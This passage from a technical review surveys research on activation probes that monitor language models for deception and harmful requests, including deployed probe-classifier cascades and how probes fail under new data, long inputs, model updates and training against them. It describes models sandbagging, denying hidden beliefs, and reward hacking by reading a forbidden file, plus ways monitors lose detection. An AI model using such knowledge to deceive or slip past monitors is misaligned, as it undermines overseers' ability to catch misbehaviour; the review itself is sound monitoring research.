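Yoo and Skapars ran the most direct test of whether the variance along a direction predicts how well it transfers. They trained a logistic regression on role-playing scenarios, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged over each reply. After they removed ambiguous replies, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained. They then applied the probe to three other datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. In the first, a trader reports on a trade and may or may not admit to using inside information. In the second, a trader who has already hidden the use of inside information is asked to confirm that none was involved. The third covers sandbagging.

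The role-play probe has an AUROC of 0.87 on the confirmations, 0.71 on the reports and 0.61 on sandbagging. New probes trained on each dataset, using only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations, reach 0.95, 0.94 and 0.87. Those components therefore still separate the classes, but the role-play probe weights them badly for the new data.

Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search to find out whether a better selection of components would help. The search starts with no components and tries each of the 100 in turn. For each candidate, it fits a probe to the role-play data and measures the AUROC on labeled examples from the new dataset. It keeps the component that raises the AUROC most, then repeats until no addition raises it by more than 0.001. The final AUROC comes from examples the search didn't use. On average, the search stops at 15 components for the reports, 8 for the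 confirmations and 14 for sandbagging.

| Probe | AUROC, insider trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all coordinates | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by greedy search | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Trained on the new dataset, 100 components | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Taking the same number of components in order of variance works as well as the greedy search only on the confirmations, where the original probe already did well. It does far worse on the other two datasets.

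Yoo and Skapars describe the greedy result as an upper bound because the search uses labels that nobody would have for a truly new kind of deception. Those labels may explain more of the success than the role-play training does. Suppose the role-play data were uninformative about sandbagging, so that each component's weight had the right sign for sandbagging only half the time. The search could still use the sandbagging labels to keep the components with the right sign and drop the rest. If the signal were spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated components with weights of equal size, the remaining half would give 71% of the best possible d-prime. That would lower the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.79, not far below the 0.83 that the search achieved. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would show how much of the result comes from selecting components with the sandbagging labels.

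Two simpler ways of choosing components also failed. Keeping the components that contribute most to the role-play probe gives a probe that transfers only about as well as the full one. Keeping those that contribute most to a probe trained on the new dataset works well for the reports, but on sandbagging the resulting probe falls below chance. This can happen when a component separates the classes in opposite directions in the two datasets, because the weights still come from the role-play data.

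Selection by a language model is better evidence because it uses no labels from the new datasets. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples that scored highest on it and the eight that scored lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. It rated no component above 6, and it gave 19 components a 6 in both runs. One of these 19 contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and another involves hedged, defensive wording like a press office's. A component that mostly separates talk of medical leave from talk of project status was rated only 3.

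A role-play probe restricted to the 19 components closes 78% of the gap to the greedy probe on the reports and 25% on sandbagging. It beats a probe on the 19 components with the most variance and a probe on the other 81. The method isn't reliable, because the greedy search picked the medical-leave component for two of the three datasets despite its low rating. All the results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset, and the reports include only 61 deceptive examples. If scores are normally distributed, even the greedy probe, with an AUROC of 0.93, would catch only about 40% of deceptive reports at a 1% false alarm rate.

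### One probe for every kind of deception

A different training set might produce a more general probe. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. However, all the training sets consisted of simple facts, so more varied training text might still have a larger effect.

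They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and 34 pairs that contrasted honesty and dishonesty in other ways. They tested the probes on ten datasets. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721. Picking the best deception type separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

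The gains were largest where the original probe did worst. On statements from MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure models to contradict what they know, a probe for dishonesty under pressure raised AUROC from the original probe's 0.374 to 0.697. For sandbagging, a concealment probe raised it from 0.518 to 0.657. The original probe already had an AUROC of 0.984 on a dataset where the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, so there was almost no room for improvement.

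New probes trained on the datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so those classes are almost perfectly separable. The AUROC of 0.374 on MASK is also below chance, so the mean difference there partly points the opposite way to the probe. One example may explain this. A prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flags the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for outright lies does not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe scores truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

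The gain of 0.108 overstates what a developer could achieve, because it comes from choosing the best of many probes on the same data used to score them. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in only 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. They also generated a dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 types and was among the top three on 8. The types also overlap, and six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, are largely interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.85 between their scores.

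More varied instructions alone don't solve the problem. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training sets of Natarajan and colleagues on their own collection of prompted lies. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. Its median across the models they tested fell from 0.84 to 0.81. It rose from 0.85 to 0.91 in DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B.

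Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on every kind of lie in their test, so its success is consistent with these results. The first direction they fitted to all their datasets together correctly classifies 85% of logical statements and every insider trading example. Natarajan and colleagues, by contrast, trained only on simple facts and chose their best single probe using three of the ten datasets, including the one where the original probe scored 0.984.

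### Lies that models were trained to tell

Most tests instruct the model to lie or put it in a situation that encourages lying. A model that had learned to lie during training might represent its lies differently. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) covers both prompted and trained lying, and the probes it tested had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings.

Cooney and colleagues argue that such results are hard to interpret because some of the models may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might say it by reflex. Labels can also be wrong. One part of *Liars' Bench* counts a model as lying when it answers a dangerous question correctly in a harmless context but incorrectly in a harmful one. A second model's labels differed for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If the second model's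 labels were all correct and the two classes were the same size, a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77 against the original labels.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. One learns that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics when asked in English. They built the models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B and trained two new probes for each. One probe follows the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The other reads the activation at the model's yes or no answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?".

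| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The first probe's AUROC shows that it retains a good deal of signal on trained lies, although its balanced accuracies make it look useless. With normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54, while a threshold midway between the classes gives 0.68. The two probes rank trained lies about equally well, so most of the difference in their balanced accuracies seems to come from where the threshold falls. Cooney and colleagues set both thresholds using ordinary chat replies. Some of the near-chance results in *Liars' Bench* could have the same cause.

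The two probes also seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model, with no added training, to hide the user's gender, the first probe still had an AUROC of only 0.68. It evidently doesn't detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The follow-up probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 on the instructed version, so the training probably caused its lower performance on the trained models.

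Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, both probes detected prompted lies more accurately in more capable models. The balanced accuracy of the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions ranged from 0.64 in Qwen3-4B to 0.95 in several larger models. Cooney and colleagues haven't tested whether detection of trained lies also improves with capability.

### Harm probes that learn the wording

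Harmful requests are easier to collect than lies, but datasets of harmful and harmless requests often differ in style. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machine probes to detect harmful prompts from the last token's activation in the final layer. Each probe was more than 98% accurate on new prompts from its training datasets. They then tested the probes on prompts from other sources. The table shows how many of these prompts the Llama-3.1 probes flagged as harmful when the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

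| Model and harmful training set | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, BeaverTails | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| 8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| 70B, BeaverTails | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the probe flags harmless prompts more than ten times as often as harmful ones, which a badly placed threshold can't explain. A likely reason is that the harmful training prompts are mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of commands. A probe could then do well in training by detecting questions.

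Several experiments by Wang and colleagues support the idea that the probes respond to wording. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on prompts from the training datasets. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of those from AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained dangerous-sounding words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

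These experiments show that the probes rely on wording, but the models may still represent harm. In the training data, every prompt with the structure of a harmful request was harmful, so training did not require the probes to separate content from form.

Llorente-Saguer obtained much better transfer by training on harmful and harmless prompts that were more similar in form. His harmful prompts came from AdvBench and his harmless ones from Alpaca, so both were mostly commands. He also removed final punctuation, because nearly all AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts rarely do. Before he removed it, a classifier using only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Averaged over 12 small models, his optimized direction separated harmful prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.99 for new AdvBench prompts and 0.96 for both HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

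His probe could still be relying partly on wording. It separates harmful prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written to sound dangerous, slightly better than from ordinary Alpaca instructions, which would be odd for a detector of harmful content. But XSTest prompts are mostly questions, which may make them easy to tell apart from harmful commands.

Testing a probe on an untrained model can show how much of its accuracy comes from wording. In an exploratory post on the forum LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace computed harm directions for Olmo 3 7B at 39 points in its training. The directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 even at the start, before the model had learned any language. When the test prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, the AUROC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 at early checkpoints but was high by the end of training. By contrast, Bao and colleagues' truth probes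 scored close to chance on a model with random weights. High accuracy on data similar to the training set is therefore weaker evidence for a harm probe than for a truth probe.

Probes trained on narrower categories of harm also lose accuracy on new data. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each of 55 categories, from employment scams to weapons, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten harmful prompts per category and ten Alpaca prompts. Probes on the residual stream averaged 0.89 accuracy on similar data. The researchers then combined the probes by taking the highest of the 55 scores and tested them on HarmBench and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Average accuracy fell to 0.60, mainly because the probes missed harmful prompts.

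Shah and colleagues also found that at all but one layer, a single direction accounts for at least 95% of the squared length of the 55 weight vectors. They take this as evidence that harmfulness has a simple structure. However, every probe compares one set of harmful questions with Alpaca prompts, so any general difference between the two sources will appear in all 55 vectors. The shared direction could therefore represent harmfulness, a difference in style, or both.

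### Changes in the model and the language

A harm direction can also stop working when the prompts stay the same but the model changes. Llorente-Saguer computed mean differences in base models and applied them to the instruction-tuned versions. The table compares their results with those of mean differences computed in the tuned models.

| Model family | Angle between the two directions | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, base direction | Detection at 1% false alarms, own direction | Detection at 1% false alarms, base direction |
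|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 82% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 83% | 75% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 75% | 18% |

In the first three families, the base direction still works well. In Gemma-3, it misses more than 80% of harmful prompts at the strict threshold, despite an AUROC of 0.92. If the scores were normally distributed, that AUROC would give a detection rate of about 37%, so a few harmless prompts probably score unusually high along the base direction. The tuned model's own direction works well, so instruction tuning has changed the direction of the mean difference without making harmful prompts hard to recognize. The cause is unknown, and the result comes from one small model with about a billion parameters.

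Removing a model's ability to refuse has much less effect. Llorente-Saguer also tested versions of the tuned models from which other developers had deleted the refusal direction in the weights. The tuned model's harm direction lost at most 0.003 AUROC when applied to these versions, even though their own harm directions differed from it by up to 42 degrees.

Training stage seems to affect harm directions in Olmo 3 as well. Maruyama and Pace found that directions from the same stage resemble each other but shift noticeably when instruction tuning begins. Their checkpoints are unevenly spaced, which makes some of the jumps between them look larger than they are.

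A change of language can turn the direction further than instruction tuning did in Gemma-3. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts in English with the same difference in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi. They projected each African-language difference onto the English one and reported what fraction of the English gap remained. In 7 or 8 billion parameter Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the fraction was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative for six of those. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

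The remaining fraction equals the cosine between the two mean differences times the ratio of their lengths. Dividing the published fractions by the cosines shows that the African-language mean differences are 28% to 60% as long as the English ones. The change in direction lowers the fraction more than the shorter length does, because the cosines are between −0.15 and 0.14 outside the exception. These figures don't show whether harmful prompts in Twi or Hausa are hard to recognize in general, since a probe trained in those languages could still separate them from harmless prompts if the noise along some direction were low enough.

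Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. The mean differences between unsafe and safe prompts for the two versions have cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Both subtract the same average of safe prompts, so they share any difference between the safe and unsafe datasets, which makes the high similarity less informative.

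It is less clear whether harm directions also change during a conversation. Llorente-Saguer tested only single prompts and lists requests that escalate over several turns as untested.

### Whether variance predicts transfer

A probe's d-prime on new data depends on the difference between the class means and the noise in that data, not on the variance in the training data. If the noise stays similar, the training variance can indicate how noisy the probe will be, but it doesn't show whether the difference between the means will still point the same way.

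Yoo and Skapars' greedy search did not favor components with high or low variance. They scaled every coordinate to the same variance, then ranked the 100 components by their total variance in the role-play data. When they ran the search on each complete dataset, the selected components had an average rank of 53 for the reports, 61 for the confirmations and 47 for sandbagging, compared with 50.5 expected from random selection. Three of the 35 selections came from the ten components with the most variance, about as many as expected by chance.

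The role-play probe depends mainly on high-variance components. The 15 that contribute most to its scores have an average rank of 12.5, and a probe limited to the top contributors transfers no better than the full one. Relying on components with high variance in the training data therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer.

This experiment can't show how well truly low-variance directions would perform. The 231 role-play examples span at most 230 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. Even the hundredth component has more variance than the average dimension, unless the remaining 130 together hold less than about 3% of the total. So nearly all the directions searched had high variance relative to the 1/d baseline.

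In Gemma-3, the base model's harm direction has a cosine of 0.29 with the tuned model's harm direction but keeps about 70% of its d-prime. If the gap between class means in the test data is parallel to the tuned model's mean difference, the within-class variance along the base direction must be less than a fifth of the variance along the tuned direction. The base direction would then be much less noisy, but it still detects harm less well because it captures too little of the gap.

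Ying and colleagues' correlation between probe scores predicts transfer, but calculating it requires a probe trained on the new data. In the few cases where researchers have measured variance in the training data, neither low nor high variance could be used instead to predict transfer.

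## What the findings mean for monitors in use

A monitor usually makes decisions by comparing each request's score with a fixed threshold. If the scores of harmless requests spread out or drift upwards, false alarms can multiply while AUROC hardly changes. Because harmful requests are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for blocking requests outright. Developers therefore tend to use probes as a first filter that takes little compute, followed by a more accurate check.

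### How noise changes the errors at a fixed threshold

If the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of them. Suppose the standard deviation then becomes k times as large, while the average and the threshold stay the same. The threshold is now only 2.33/k standard deviations above the average, and the false-alarm rate is

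1 − Φ(2.33 / k)

The rate rises to about 6% if the standard deviation is 1.5 times as large, and to about 12% if it is twice as large. The proportional increase is largest at strict thresholds.

| False-alarm rate at the start | Standard deviation 1.5 times as large | Standard deviation twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 21% |
| 1% | 6% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |

Noise also makes probes miss harmful requests. A probe with a d-prime of 4 catches 95% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the standard deviation of the probe's scores grows by half in both classes, the same threshold catches 87%. The developer can raise the threshold until the probe flags 1% of harmless requests again, but it then catches 63% of harmful ones because d-prime has fallen to 2.7.

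New kinds of text add variance to the scores. If the within-class variance was s² and the new text adds a, then k = √(1 + a/s²), so the same added variance raises the false-alarm rate more along a low-noise direction, as in the earlier two-dimensional example. An added variance of 1.25 raises the rate from 1% to 2% along a direction where s² was 4, to 6% where it was 1, and to 17% where it was 0.25.

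Low noise also lets the developer set a higher threshold to allow for such changes. Suppose the class means are 4 apart and s² is 0.25. The 1% threshold is 1.16 above the harmless average, far below most harmful requests. A threshold midway between the classes would flag almost no harmless requests at first. After the same added variance, it would flag 5% of harmless requests, compared with 17% at the 1% threshold, and would still catch 95% of harmful ones.

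### Rare harm and the second check

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a probe catches 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate, which requires a d-prime of about 3.2. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful. The probe catches about 80 of these and also flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If the standard deviation of the probe's scores grows by half and the threshold stays the same, it catches about 71 harmful requests and flags about 60,000 harmless ones.

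A stricter threshold doesn't help much. Flagging only 80 harmless requests in a million would require a threshold almost 3.8 standard deviations above the average for harmless requests, and the probe would then catch only about 27 of the 100 harmful requests.

Sending the flagged requests to a second check works better. If that check recognizes 90% of the harmful requests it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones, the two stages together catch 72 harmful requests and stop 100 harmless ones. The second check reads only 1% of the traffic, so it can be a language model that would be too expensive to run on everything. This calculation assumes that the requests the probe misclassifies are no harder than others for the second check to classify.

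Since flagged requests are no longer refused automatically, the probe's threshold can also be looser. At a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, the same probe flags 94 of the 100 harmful requests, though the second check then has more harmless ones to clear. The second check cannot catch the other six harmful requests because it only receives what the probe flags.

### Probes on live traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as the model writes. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision uses a weighted average of both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

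In December 2025, the system ran on live traffic in a shadow deployment, which records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the requests it received. We can't tell from the refusal rate alone how many of the 500 refused requests were harmful. A similar cascade with a small language model as its first stage refused 0.036% of traffic but needed eight times as much computation.

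Cunningham and colleagues also had to deal with noise from one token to the next. Their system stops a reply as soon as the score crosses the threshold, so one noisy token could block a harmless answer. They therefore average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in deployment. If the noise were independent across tokens, averaging 16 of them would cut its standard deviation to a quarter. Neighboring tokens share much of their context, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

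A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to obtain dangerous information, with both set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two such classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. This is evidence that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, which is necessary for a cascade to work well.

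Other deployed systems have a similar design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, OpenAI added classifiers that read internal activations to the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the output while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. NeuralTrust also writes that Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse for Claude Opus 5 use a probe to screen all traffic and pass flagged conversations to a language model trained as a classifier.

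The second check can also be a more complex probe on the same activations. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply coordinates, first in pairs and then in larger groups. The system computes the extra terms only while the estimated probability of harm stays close to one half. In tests on four models with up to 30 billion parameters, this cascade performed as well as computing every term for every prompt, while using only slightly more compute than the linear probe. For some models and categories of harm, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10%.

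### Long inputs and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe can work on short prompts and fail on long ones. The researchers trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions, for example about how a past breach worked. The findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

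The training prompts were short, but the long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code. The table shows error rates for several probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request. The last column is an average over all nine test sets that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Short attacks missed | Weighted error |
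|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Rolling-means probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Probe found by automated search | 1.7% | 4.8% | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.0% |

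The linear probe misses nearly every long attack because it averages over all tokens. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens makes up about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely moves the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a prompt this long the harmful tokens still get too little weight.

Taking the highest token score instead of the average avoids this dilution but makes the result sensitive to noise. The highest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above. A threshold suited to short prompts can therefore be too low for long ones. The MultiMax probe, which learns several scores per token and adds up the highest value of each score across the prompt, flags 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with more scores per token flags 82%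 of them, but only 1.1% of short harmless prompts.

Kramár and colleagues tested four remedies. The first was to change how the probe combines tokens. Their rolling-means probe reduces noise by taking weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, then keeps the highest average. It handles long prompts almost as well as the attention probe trained on them, without the 22-fold increase in training cost that came from training on long prompts. The second was to have AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, try about 2,500 probe designs. The best one performed about as well as the rolling-means probe.

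They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This typically lowered the weighted error by only 0.3 percentage points, while the choice of probe design lowered it from 6.4% to 2.5%. They then tested a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest to a language model. When the cascade sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars are wide.

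These error rates come from chosen test sets, so rates on live traffic may differ. The rolling-means probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts. Suppose its error rates were the same in use and one request in 10,000 were an attack. In a million requests, the probe would then catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless requests.

The rolling-means probe misses 26% of attacks that unfold over several turns of a conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash does. No classifier did best on every test set, and none of the remedies made probes much harder to evade deliberately.

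### What a model update does to the threshold

A developer who replaces the model but keeps the probe and its threshold can get very different error rates. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for probes that detect harmful prompts, in 18 comparisons between successive versions of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old version, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one.

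The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons. In the worst case, from the base version of Mistral 7B to its chat version, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, and the false-alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its former value.

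Nine of the ten increases came from updates that started with a base model, which developers are less likely to deploy. Of the eight updates to instruction-tuned models, six kept the rate within a factor of two. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differ in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on both the average and the spread of its scores on harmless prompts. If the scores are normally distributed, a rate of 15% could come from a rise of 1.3 standard deviations in the average or from a spread 2.3 times as large. Shire and Kim took the old scores of harmless prompts, gave them the average and standard deviation measured after the update, and calculated the resulting false-alarm rate. They compared it with the true rate in 120 cases where the rate had clearly changed for an earlier set of probes at various layers.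 The calculated rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate in 103 cases, compared with 32 when only the average was adjusted. A change in within-class noise therefore explains much of the change in the false-alarm rate, although this calculation doesn't predict the change in advance because it uses measurements from after the update.

The false-alarm rate is simple to repair if the developer has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons. Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 40% before the update.

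### When training uses the probe

Developers may also use a probe's score during training to discourage behavior that is hard to identify from the model's output. This training changes the activations that the probe reads, so the probe can stop working even when the model still represents the concept. Fel and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: the concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain in a nonlinear form that no linear probe can detect.

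In experiments with language models, the concept's representation mainly moved. One experiment trained Qwen3.5-9B to combine given numbers to reach a target number. The model had been told not to read a file that contained the target. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it opened the file in about 15% of attempts at first and in 100% within ten updates. Penalizing high probe scores almost eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly.

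The effect on the probe depended on how training used its score. If the score only lowers the reward, training makes high-scoring answers less likely. If training also passes gradients through the score, it can lower an answer's score by changing the activations without changing the answer. The table compares the original probe with a linear probe refitted on the trained model. "Harmful answers" refers to Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its refusals disabled. In the sycophancy experiment, the penalty discouraged OLMo 3 7B from basing its preferences between answers on the sycophancy direction.

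| Experiment | Measure | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden file, score as reward only | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file, gradients through score | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers, gradients through score, 50 updates | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmful answers, gradients through score, Mistral, 400 updates | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |
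| Sycophancy, penalty on reliance | AUROC | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

After 400 updates, the original harm probe ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A nonlinear probe's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the refitted linear probe's, so there was little sign that the model had begun to represent harmfulness nonlinearly. When the original probe served only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The angle between the old and new mean differences is an unreliable warning sign, because one reward rotated the mean difference by about 50 degrees while the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84.

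The other two outcomes appeared in a vision model that classifies birds and in a small artificial network. In the vision model, Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed linear information about the background from a middle layer during training. A refitted linear probe then had an AUROC of only 0.59 for the background, but a nonlinear one exceeded 0.98. The information became linearly readable again within two layers. With a different penalty at the last layer, even a refitted nonlinear probe fell towards chance, which suggests the layer no longer represented the background.

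The small network shows why frequent updates to the training probe may not help. When Fel and colleagues updated the removed direction every 20 steps or less often, the concept kept returning in a linear form. When they updated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4% of the concept's variance, while a small neural network could explain 99%. The language-model experiments didn't reproduce this, because a new linear probe could still read harmfulness even when the harm probe was refitted after every update.

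The refitted scores are encouraging, but those for the forbidden file and harmful answers come from existing texts that the trained model read but did not write. A monitor has to recognize the trained model's own misbehavior, which may look different. The experiments on harmful answers also used only one training run per setting.

### Checks that the evidence supports

Developers can track the within-class variance of a probe's scores without labeling live traffic. Harmful requests are so rare that the gap between the classes adds almost nothing to the total variance, so the variance of all scores is nearly equal to the variance among harmless requests. Developers can also estimate the average and standard deviation much more precisely than the tail. If scores are normal, a sample of 1,000 requests gives the standard deviation to within about 2%, but only about ten of those requests, give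 or take three, exceed a threshold set to flag 1% of traffic.

Shire and Kim tested a check of this kind on stored harmless prompts after model updates. Using only the average and standard deviation, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the cases with a doubled or halved rate. Since real scores can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, a developer with enough traffic should also count how many requests score above the threshold.

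AUROC can also be high when detection is poor at strict thresholds, as it was for the old harm direction in Gemma-3, so evaluators should report the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use. A 0.1% false-alarm rate requires a larger test set, because only one in 1,000 harmless prompts would score above the threshold.

After every model update, the developer should reset the threshold and refit the probe. Resetting the threshold corrects a change in the average or spread of the harmless scores. It can't correct a change in the concept's direction, as happened in Gemma-3 and when training passed gradients through the probe. Refitting needs labeled harmful examples, though *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) finds that useful probes may need very few positive examples if negative ones are plentiful. But one of its main tests was spam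 detection, which is much simpler than recognizing a new form of deception. A developer who used a probe in training needs a separate set of labeled examples to check whether that probe still works.

Test data should also come from sources not used in training. Tests on familiar data did not reveal that the linear Gemini probe fails on long attacks or that some harm probes rely on wording. Spot checks of live traffic are also unlikely to reveal such failures. If a probe misses 20 harmful requests in a million, a random sample of 10,000 requests has only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them.

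Even an imperfect probe can be worth using because it takes little compute. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The realistic alternative to a probe is often to check a random sample, since running a large classifier on everything takes too much compute.

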